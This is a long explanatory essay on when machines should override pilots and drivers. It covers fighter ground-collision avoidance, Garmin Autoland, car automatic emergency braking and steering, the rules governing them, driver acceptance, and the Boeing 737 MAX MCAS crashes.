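Acting late limits nuisance interventions because nearly every pilot who is in control has pulled up by then. A continued dive is therefore evidence that the pilot is not in control, and the computer needs no sensor to check whether the pilot is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented in one of 100,000 dives. With three seconds left, half of the other pilots may still be diving on purpose, so a system that acted then would interrupt about 50,000 of them to save one. With 0.8 seconds left, it would interrupt perhaps two.

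The designers also ranked their aims for the system: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the mission, and only then prevent collisions. Although preventing collisions is the system's purpose, ranking it last determines what the computer should do in uncertain cases. According to Skoog's slides, it should manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that doing so will not make things worse. The system also checks its own data for errors throughout.

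On 5 May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona fainted while turning an F-16 at more than 8 g. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the aircraft fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor called "recover" from another aircraft. The student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. In Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student recalls waking to the instructor's voice, being confused for "one second", and then pulling back, by which time the system had already begun the recovery.

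Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's 2 December 2026 report, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* ("Israeli F-16s to be fitted with American ground-collision avoidance system"). According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into the ground. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

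The 98% is an estimate of the share of past crashes the design would have prevented, not a success rate in service. Counting saves also involves judgement. The first pilot saved, in 2014, was conscious and helped to pull up, reaching 7 g and recovering about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. Without the system, that pilot might or might not have pulled up a moment later. The unconscious student is a much clearer case of a save.

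Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If the tests were typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would be below about 1 in 550, with 95% confidence. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that on the last test flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert without setting off the system.

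Nuisance recoveries still happen. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep recalled three in 1,000 flying hours in one unit, and said early users often complained about them when firing at ground targets. At that rate, the more than 600 F-16s with the system would together have 12 nuisance recoveries after flying less than seven hours each, whereas the 12 saves took years. The rate comes from one pilot's memory and may be far too high for ordinary flying, but it shows why the designers needed false interventions to be harmless as well as rare. An unwanted climb spoils an attack and wastes some fuel before the pilot regains control.

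Pilots can switch the system off, override it, or pull harder than it does. Many resisted it at first because they did not want to give up control and expected nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals. Many changed their minds after it saved its first life, within weeks of installation. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the main reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also liked watching the arrowheads close, and they liked that the system flew the recovery they would have flown themselves.

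Test pilots know far more about such a system than most of its users do. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could trust it too much. The arrowheads show exactly how much room is left, so a pilot could use them to fly lower than before. The system would then have to save pilots from dangers they would not have risked without it.

Other forces are now adopting it. Israel is fitting it to its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week (2026).

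### The Autoland flight in Colorado

Garmin Autoland handles a much slower emergency. It is designed for small aircraft, many of which have only one pilot, and gives passengers a way to survive if that pilot collapses. Anyone on board can start it with a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot has not touched the controls for a set time, or if the cabin loses pressure, because people pass out at high altitude without enough oxygen. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts what it is going to do, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

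Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the emergency systems engaged automatically when the cabin air became too thin. The aircraft turned north-east and descended to 18,000 feet.

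By 2:05, controllers at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, were moving other traffic out of the way. The King Air was about 25 nautical miles away, still level over high ground, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*. A few minutes later, a computer-generated voice on the tower's frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing on runway 30R. The aircraft circled down south-east of the airport and landed about 36 minutes after take-off. Two people climbed out with their backpacks and spoke to a firefighter, and neither needed treatment.

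The pilots were conscious throughout. The operator said they chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could not use only part of the emergency system. They watched it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Another pilot heard someone who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, but the tower's recordings contain no human voice from the King Air.

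These reasons come from the company whose pilots made the choice. The US Federal Aviation Administration said it was investigating, as AvBrief reports in *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The National Transportation Safety Board said only that it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to a statement reproduced in aviazionecivile.it's *La prima volta dell'Autoland*.

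If the operator's account is right, Autoland took control without a command and kept it because the two pilots, who could have taken it back, judged that leaving it in control was safer. Their decision is defensible because a pilot short of oxygen may feel well while becoming confused, and the aircraft would still have landed if a mask had failed. But relying on Autoland also carried a risk, since it could not abandon a bad landing and try again.

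The false report of incapacitation was a separate error. The system detected low cabin pressure, which can make pilots pass out, and announced that they had. Controllers had to plan for an aircraft with nobody in command and warned other crews that the airport might stay closed for 30 to 60 minutes. This was a sensible precaution, but they could have planned better if they had known the pilots were awake. A message such as "cabin pressure lost, pilot not responding" would have reported only what the system could detect, and a button for the crew to confirm they were conscious would have been better still.

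Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October that the only recorded emergency use was still the one in Colorado. One success is very weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The case for Autoland therefore rests mainly on testing and on how bad the alternative is. Without it, a passenger may have to land the plane, as one did successfully in 2024 after the pilot of another King Air died of a cardiac arrest in flight (AIN, *NTSB*, 2026).

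### What makes an override acceptable

| System | Trigger | Action | Pilot's power to cancel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus envelope protection | A command that would stall or overload the aircraft | Limits the command | None in normal operation | Accidents that support each side, but no fair comparison of rates |
| Boeing 777 envelope protection | A similar command | Resists the command | Use more force | The same |
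| TCAS | Another aircraft on a possible collision course | Calls out an instruction | Pilots can decline to follow it | Simulations and service use; failed at Überlingen when one crew followed the controller |
| Auto ACAS | The last moment to avoid another aircraft | Flies an agreed escape | None while "maintain" locks the controls | Flight tests |
| Auto GCAS | The last moment to avoid the ground | Rolls upright and pulls up | Switch it off, override it or pull harder | 1,670 test recoveries and 12 aircraft saved |
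| Garmin Autoland | A button, an inactive pilot or lost cabin pressure | Flies to an airport and lands | Resume manual control | Tests and one emergency landing |

An override is easiest to accept when the pilot is incapacitated. But Autoland only infers incapacity, from cabin pressure or a lack of pilot activity, much as Auto GCAS infers it when the pilot does not pull up. Both systems also help conscious pilots, so incapacity cannot fully explain why their overrides are acceptable.

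A narrow task helps because the system needs less information about what the pilot wants. Nearly every pilot about to hit the ground wants to climb, and the way to do that is nearly always to roll upright and pull up. Landing somewhere else is a much broader task, involving weather, terrain, runway length and the cause of the emergency. The Colorado crew might have chosen a different route or descended sooner if the system had let them take over part of the task.

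The machine also has to be able to identify the danger reliably. A mountain on a reliable map is one of the easiest dangers to identify. Another aircraft is less predictable because someone is flying it. A faulty sensor can indicate a danger that doesn't exist, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, and a computer with a narrow task can then make matters worse by repeating the same wrong correction.

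An automated override can last longer if the pilot can cancel it, and a brief override has less need of a cancel option. Autoland controlled the King Air for long enough to cross a mountain range, which would be hard to justify if the pilots could not have taken back control. A fighter pilot with half a second left before recovery becomes impossible has little use for a right to cancel. That pilot keeps authority through the option to switch the system off beforehand, the system's long wait before it acts, and the return of control a few seconds later.

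Airbus's limits are narrow and usually brief, but they can oppose a conscious pilot's deliberate command, and the pilot cannot overcome them by using more force on the controls. This may be why people still argue about them after decades of service, while few object to a computer that pulls an unconscious pilot out of a dive. Similarly, people in the driving simulator accepted automatic braking but resisted a system that blocked their lane changes.

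Automatic control of aborted take-offs would have fewer of these advantages. The pilots are awake, the danger is often unclear, and a computer that stopped the aircraft by mistake could not then resume the take-off.

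## Cars that brake or steer against the driver

Emergency braking in a car is a narrow, brief task, like a fighter's automatic recovery from a dive. The danger is harder to judge in a car, because a pedestrian may step back onto the kerb, while terrain is fixed. Emergency steering is harder to justify than braking, because a driver who swerves has already chosen an escape path and the car may steer towards a different one.

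### How a car brakes by itself

Emergency braking has up to six steps:

1. Radar, cameras or both pick up what is ahead, and the computer sorts it into vehicles, people and harmless objects such as road signs.
2. The computer divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A car travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, is 2.25 seconds from a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead.
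3. When that time falls below a first threshold, the car warns the driver.
4. Some cars then brake gently, which sheds a little speed and gives the driver a physical cue.
5. If the driver still does nothing and the time falls below a second threshold, the car brakes hard. If the driver brakes too weakly, the car adds the missing force.
6. The car releases the brakes when the danger has passed, when it has stopped, or when the driver cancels the intervention, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

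The US standard for these systems is FMVSS 127, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. When warning the driver, the car must light up a red symbol near the driver's line of sight, turn down the radio, and play a sound that pulses 6 to 12 times a second at 15 to 30 decibels above the noise in the car.

Hard braking usually starts late, for example 0.8 seconds before impact, according to De Winter and colleagues. Starting late reduces false interventions, as it does in the fighter's recovery system, but it also limits how much the car can slow before impact. A car with closing speed v and deceleration a can avoid contact only if it starts braking when the time to collision is at least v/(2a). At 7 m/s², as in the earlier braking example, a car that starts braking at 0.8 seconds can stop from about 40 km/h, but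 from 80 km/h it hits the obstacle at 56 km/h.

To avoid contact from 80 km/h, the same car must start braking 1.6 seconds before impact. If it first brakes gently, at 3 m/s² for half a second, it must start about 0.3 seconds earlier, when the driver is more likely to have a plan that the computer cannot detect. But the driver then has half a second to cancel before the hard braking starts.

### How many crashes it prevents

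The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that automatic braking cuts crashes into the vehicle ahead by 50%, and that versions that detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. NHTSA cites both estimates in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the final rule that created FMVSS 127.

The 50% figure comes from a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, which compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle in 22 US states for cars with the system and the same models without it. Cars that had only a warning crashed into the vehicle ahead 27% less often. Braking therefore reduced these crashes more than warning did, as Inagaki and Sheridan's model predicts, although the trucking fleets described earlier showed the opposite.

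Cicchino's study did not assign drivers to cars at random. Many of the systems were optional extras, and people who pay for a safety option may drive more carefully than people who don't. Comparing cars of the same model does not remove that difference.

In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, tried another way to account for how much people drive and in what traffic. As a proxy for both, it used how often another vehicle hit a car from behind, and it compared this with how often cars hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

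The method assumes that automatic braking does not change how often a car is hit from behind. If it raised that rate by 5%, an apparent reduction of 50% would really be 47.5%. The error is small unless sudden stops cause many more rear impacts, so two different study designs both give a reduction of about half.

The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. The partnership found a reduction of only 9% in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Cicchino's later study, which produced the 25% to 27% figure, found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night. That gap is serious because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA.

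NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in 2019, and 6,272 pedestrians died on US roads that year. The estimate is modest, probably in part because about 90% of new light vehicles already had some form of automatic braking by 2022, so the standard adds only the benefit of stronger systems.

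### When the car steers

The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, but the time it needs to move sideways hardly changes with speed. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² needs √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds, to move 2 metres sideways and clear an obstacle, not counting the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten up again.

| Closing speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
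|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.6 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 60 km/h | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 2.0 s | 0.9 s |

Above about 45 km/h, steering can still prevent a collision for a time after braking no longer can. The driver in the earlier example, who reacts after 1.5 seconds at 100 km/h, has 38 metres left, or 1.4 seconds. The driver cannot stop in that distance but could still steer around the obstacle if the next lane is clear.

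By the same figures, to avoid contact from 100 km/h, a car must start braking a full second before a skilled driver would need to swerve. At high speed, automatic braking will therefore sometimes start when the driver has seen the obstacle and is about to steer around it.

Braking can also weaken a swerve, because a tyre has limited grip to share between slowing and turning. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² in total, braking at 7 m/s² leaves √(9² − 7²), or 5.7 m/s², for turning. Braking at 8.5 m/s² leaves only 3.0 m/s², so moving 2 metres sideways takes 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. A designer who wants to respect a driver's swerve can therefore have the car ease the brakes when the driver turns the wheel sharply.

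Emergency steering also requires more information than braking. A car that brakes stays in its lane, so the main new danger is the vehicle behind. Swerving requires a clear space, and a car that misjudges that space may hit someone who was in no danger. The system also has to choose a side. If a pedestrian hesitates in the road and the driver steers left while the system steers right, the two inputs may cancel out and the car may go straight ahead.

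In a 2020 driving-simulator experiment by Akshay Bhardwaj and others, which de Winter and colleagues describe, a car had to steer around a pedestrian. In one arrangement, the automation disconnected the steering wheel and steered alone. In the others, it applied strong or weak forces to a wheel that the driver could still turn. The researchers also made the automation fail on purpose, either by doing nothing or by steering into oncoming traffic.

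When the automation was right, disconnecting the driver from the steering worked best, because shared control still needed a good response from the driver. When the automation steered into oncoming traffic, drivers whose steering wheel was still connected could sometimes save themselves. Strong forces on the steering wheel suppressed more of the drivers' mistaken steering, but they were uncomfortable, and drivers sometimes couldn't overcome them when the automation was wrong.

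From these results, de Winter estimates the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in 1%. There would be 10 collisions with the driver disconnected, 55 with strong forces and 228 with weak ones. By this estimate, disconnecting the driver would still result in the fewest collisions even if the automation were right only 75% of the time.

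But de Winter's calculation starts with 1,000 real emergencies and leaves out needless swerves. The invented braking figures used earlier had about 10.5 false interventions for each justified one, a rate that would add 10,500 false swerves to 1,000 justified ones. If 2% of the false swerves caused a crash that a driver with a connected steering wheel would have prevented, full steering authority would lose almost all its advantage over weak steering forces. It therefore needs a much lower rate of false interventions than braking does, because a needless swerve is far more dangerous than a needless touch of the brakes.

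UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, requires that drivers be able to override any steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. Carmakers that sell under UN rules may therefore offer emergency steering during manual driving, but only if the driver can override it.

### What the rules allow

FMVSS 127 requires cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests at up to 80 km/h, the car must avoid touching a stationary vehicle without help from the driver. In tests at 70 to 100 km/h, the driver also brakes, starting one second after the warning. In other tests, the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 km/h, or slows down while the test car follows 12 to 40 metres behind.

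Under the standard, carmakers may not fit a switch that lets the driver turn off automatic braking, except in police vehicles. They may let the system switch off in some situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode, but in nearly all cases it must come back on the next time the driver starts the car.

Carmakers can choose whether to let the driver cancel a single intervention, because the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations neither give the driver that right nor oblige the car to ignore the accelerator. In the tests with a stationary or slower vehicle ahead, the test driver lifts off the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so these tests do not show whether the car would keep braking if the driver kept pressing the accelerator.

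The standard is law, but no carmaker has to meet it yet, and large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a release dated 24 November 2026, announced a plan to move the deadline to 2031. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after publication. In NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on unwanted braking.

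Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The standard also faces a court challenge. A federal appeals court in Washington put that case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

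Most new American cars have automatic braking because of a voluntary pledge. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 participating carmakers have kept their 2016 pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles. The pledge's performance requirement was modest. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA points out that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph. Many current models perform much better than the pledge required.

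UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans in Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. It requires less braking performance than FMVSS 127, since a car must avoid a stationary vehicle only from speeds up to about 40 km/h and may hit it at reduced speed from higher ones. The regulation explicitly requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking by any positive action that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator right down or using the indicator. If the system can be switched off, doing so must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on at the next start.

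A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake, as in the earlier parking example, will also press it all the way down. In 2024 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a separate regulation for systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal near an obstacle. The two rules therefore treat similar pedal presses in opposite ways, and a car with both systems must detect whether the driver intends to accelerate.

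UN Regulation 157 applies to cars that keep their lane and control their speed on motorways without supervision. Since 2023 it has allowed them to do this at up to 130 km/h. The driver can normally take over by steering with enough force for long enough, or by braking harder than the system. But if the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or suppress its effect. It may also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger.

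| Rule | May the driver cancel? | May the car suppress dangerous input? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | The carmaker decides | The carmaker decides | Compliance due in 2029; proposal to move it to 2031 |
| UN Regulation 152 | Yes, by a positive action | It contains no such power | In force; the EU requires emergency braking in new cars |
| UN Regulation 157 | Usually, but the system may delay the handover in an emergency | Yes, if the input would cause an imminent collision | In force; carmakers may offer the system but need not |

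Of the two UN regulations, only the one for cars already driving themselves permits hard protection. This is reasonable because a driver who has been reading and suddenly grabs the wheel knows less about the traffic than the system does, while a driver who has been steering may know more than the system.

Speed limiters raise a different issue because there is usually no emergency. EU law has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The car reads the speed limit from signs or a map and alerts the driver or pushes back on the accelerator. The driver must still be able to exceed the limit and to switch the system off. De Winter suggests that limiters could instead make speeding impossible. The best argument for that, as with the drive to the maternity ward, is that speeding endangers other people.

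### Whether drivers accept being overridden

The rules permit braking more readily than steering, and drivers seem to have similar preferences. In the simulator experiments described earlier, which Toshiyuki Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Y. Nagai published in 2007 and 2008, people accepted automatic braking more readily than a car that blocked their lane changes. Warnings prevented fewer accidents than these interventions in both situations because some drivers ignored them.

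Inagaki and Sheridan see soft protection as one remedy for lane changes and think letting the driver take back control could also help when a car brakes by mistake.

In *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested something closer to a full takeover. They put 24 people in a driving simulator built from a BMW cockpit and told them the car could intervene in dangerous situations. On one route, each participant pulled away from a stop line just as a police car crossed the junction at high speed. The car braked and steered slightly to the left to avoid it. Half the participants heard a double beep, and the other half heard a voice explain that the car had overridden them to prevent an accident.

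On the other route, nothing dangerous happened. The researchers asked participants to take a photograph and send a message while driving, so that they missed a sign telling them to turn left. At the last moment, the car braked hard and made the turn for them.

After the near miss with the police car, 23 of the 24 participants wanted such a system in their own car. The other man thought he had the situation under control and felt accused of a mistake when it beeped. Some people liked the automatic turn because they often got lost, while others disliked feeling that they were in an emergency when they were not.

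These results do not fit neatly with Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture that people resist being stopped from doing what they want. Pulling out in front of a police car is a wrong-action case, and nearly everyone welcomed being stopped. Missing a turn is closer to a missing-action case, and people fought the car by steering against it, braking or accelerating. Acceptance may depend more on whether drivers can tell why the car has acted. Everyone could see the police car go past, but a driver changing lanes may never notice the car in the blind spot, and people looking at their phones had no idea why their own car was turning.

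Participants were much less enthusiastic when the researchers asked about trust in general terms. Only 8 preferred to hand over control in critical situations, 10 said it would depend, and 6 wanted to drive without automation. The two answers are compatible, though Maurer and colleagues treat them as inconsistent. Someone can want a car to prevent one obvious crash without wanting it to take charge whenever the driving gets difficult. This is another reason to ask drivers for advance consent to specific interventions.

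The result of 23 out of 24 is probably too favourable. The participants came from Bosch, which makes driver-assistance systems, and a nearby university, and all but one described themselves as keen on technology. They had also just watched the system succeed. Fourteen said they would stop using the system if it made a mistake and they lost trust in it, and only two said they would continue.

Almost all of them also wanted a warning before the car took over, but often there is no time for one, as when the police car appeared. An explanation during or after the override may be the best substitute. When the car turned by itself, 8 of the 12 people who heard only a beep disliked that feedback, compared with 2 of the 12 who heard a voice. People who heard the beep looked confused or frightened afterwards, while those who heard the voice smiled or laughed.

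When the driver has some time to respond, the wording and urgency of a warning may help. Zhang and colleagues tested voice alarms that became more urgent the further a driver's choice was from the best one. The alarms improved people's choices but required some extra mental effort. Only 8 people took part.

A 2017 survey by David Kidd and others, which de Winter and colleagues cite, found that drivers trusted commercial lane-keeping systems that push on the steering wheel less than they trusted adaptive cruise control or warnings, partly because of discomfort. In 2022, Sebastiaan Petermeijer and others had a car steer itself too close to a parked vehicle on a test track. Some drivers could correct it by pushing against the wheel, while others switched the automation off when they intervened. Drivers preferred being able to push, although they felt the wheel push back. People therefore seem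 to dislike a wheel that resists them, but less so when they can correct a mistake without taking over completely.

### Giving control back

An override also has to end, and drivers may not know when it has. In the experiment by Maurer and colleagues, most participants kept pressing the accelerator while the car braked to avoid the police car. They had been pulling away from the junction, and the car stopped before they could lift their feet.

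If steady pressure on the accelerator could cancel the braking, most of those drivers would have cancelled it without meaning to. A sensible rule would let drivers cancel it only by changing what they do with the pedal, such as pressing much harder, although a panicking driver might do that too.

The accelerator also matters when the car gives control back. Suppose the brakes release while the driver is still pressing the pedal hard enough to accelerate at 3 m/s². The car moves 1.5 metres in the first second and 6 metres in the first two, which is enough to carry it back into the junction. The car could prevent this by ignoring the accelerator until the driver has released it.

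Some people lifted their feet when they heard the spoken explanation, which was a useful side effect. But they then waited longer than the others before driving on, and one asked, "may I now drive again?" Sitting still in the middle of a junction is also dangerous, so telling drivers when the override ends, for example with "you have control", may be as important as telling them when it begins.

Returning control after half an hour of automated driving is harder, because the driver has to work out again what the traffic is doing. Under Regulation 157, the driver therefore normally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. That is longer than most of the takeover times reported earlier, though some drivers needed more than 20 seconds. According to de Winter and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz's first system of this kind worked only on certain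 stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, where the car could usually give that much notice. If the driver never responds, the car still has to bring itself to a safe stop.

### Sharing control or trading it

Because giving control back to the driver is difficult, some engineers argue that a car should never take it away. De Winter, Petermeijer and David Abbink wrote their paper as a debate. Abbink argues for sharing control, de Winter argues for trading it, and Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions. All three first agree on six pitfalls of automation. People lose track of the situation or of what the machine is doing, lose skill, have too little to do or suddenly too much, take more risks, rely on the machine too much, or stop using it.

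Abbink thinks that shared control reduces most of these problems. The car constantly applies small forces to the steering wheel or accelerator, and the driver can follow them or push against them. The driver therefore feels what the automation is doing and stays involved. Abbink thinks trading control works in aviation because pilots are selected and trained, fly in pairs and usually have more time to respond, advantages that ordinary drivers lack.

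Abbink's evidence includes a 2008 simulator study by Frank Flemisch and others, in which the automation failed just before a bend without alerting the driver. Drivers who had been sharing control kept the car on the road. All the drivers who had handed it over to the automation ran off the road before they could recover.

De Winter replies that a total failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that designers should weigh it against the crashes automation prevents every day. The benefits of shared control are also small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with shared control. They also drove faster with the assistance, at 113 km/h instead of 106. That lengthens the braking distance by about 15%, which could easily outweigh an improvement of 1.3 centimetres. Weakening the assistance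 as the car went faster prevented the extra speed.

De Winter also argues that sharing control preserves human error. If the driver must agree before the car can avoid a crash, a distracted or frightened driver can still cause one, as in the emergency-steering experiment. And when the driver and the car respond differently, they push against each other.

The two also disagree about whether emergency braking belongs in the debate. Abbink accepts it but sets it aside, because it acts only when a person could not, and nobody keeps a foot on the accelerator and relies on it to stop the car. De Winter thinks this is a convenient way to exclude the best example of traded control. De Winter is right that it is traded control, since the car takes over the braking, but Abbink's argument explains why it avoids most of the pitfalls. The driver is still driving, and a system that acts for a second every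 few years does not make them lose skill or stop watching the road. The success of emergency braking therefore does not show that a car can safely drive for an hour and then hand control back.

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between trading and sharing control should depend on how complicated the surroundings are. On a motorway with clear limits, a car can give long notice, so trading control works well. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have to respond, so a driver who remains responsible should keep sharing control or at least keep hands near the wheel. Emergency braking suits traded control even in a city because the decision is simple. When a crash is about to happen, braking hard is nearly always the best response. Petermeijer admits that this is a hypothesis, since few experiments have compared traded and shared control using the same underlying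 automation.

In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) argue that engineers should leave a task to people until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability, and then hand it over in one step. They call this the cliff-edge principle. A system that works nearly all the time is the most dangerous kind, because people come to rely on it and are out of practice when it fails. The driver then has to take over in the situations that were too hard for the machine.

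This is a much stronger case against cars that steer and control their speed while the driver watches than against emergency braking. Young and Stanton accept automation of a limited task that needs a response beyond human ability, such as stability control. Braking within half a second is such a task, but keeping the car in its lane for two hours is not, because people can do it and will lose attention if they only supervise.

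Their demand for perfect reliability is hard to defend, however. They acknowledge models in which automated cars that are only slightly safer than people save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but doubt that these models account for the mistakes people make when working with automation. That doubt applies only to cars that need a human fallback. If cars that need none, such as the ones without steering wheels that de Winter mentions, were already safer than human drivers, waiting for them to be perfect would lead to more deaths.

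In the meantime, Young and Stanton would use the same sensors to inform drivers. A car could display the gap to the car ahead and how fast it is closing, which people judge badly by eye, and leave the driver to control the gap. This would keep drivers practised and attentive during ordinary driving. It would do little for a driver looking at a phone when the car ahead brakes, because that driver would not see the display either.

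## When the machine is wrong

The main reason for letting a machine override a driver or pilot is that the person may react too slowly, but someone who reacts slowly will also have trouble correcting the machine. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. The driver has to notice the braking, work out that the road is clear, decide to cancel the intervention and press the accelerator. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the car will have slowed by 38 km/h.

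Machines go wrong in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not help with another. A sensor may supply false data, or the sensors may work properly while the software misinterprets their data. The person and the machine may work against each other. The automation may also suddenly stop working and leave the person in control.

### False sensor data: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop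 or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both crashes that followed. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. When the crew retracted the flaps after take-off from Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each command, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

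Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it already was, so small shortfalls in the pilots' corrections added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only 2 degrees. After five commands, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place, the same as if they had ignored one command.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down commands, the captain disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. A crew that identified the fault in time could therefore survive it.

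On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also appears to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft still crashed. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. After a second command, the crew apparently used the cutout switches. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric switches that could have moved the stabiliser back, so the crew had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The recorded data suggest that the stabiliser motor was reconnected about 32 seconds before impact. The crew made two brief nose-up corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

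Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise the movement and take "immediate action" to correct it. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries weaker design requirements. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning that shook the control column or the alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews faced all of these while working out why the nose kept dropping.

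The false readings on the Lion Air flight came from a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had hit the Ethiopian plane's sensor, and complained that Ethiopia's final report left out the NTSB's evidence for this. Besides the faulty sensor, Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on design flaws, regulatory lapses and false assumptions about how pilots would respond, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019).

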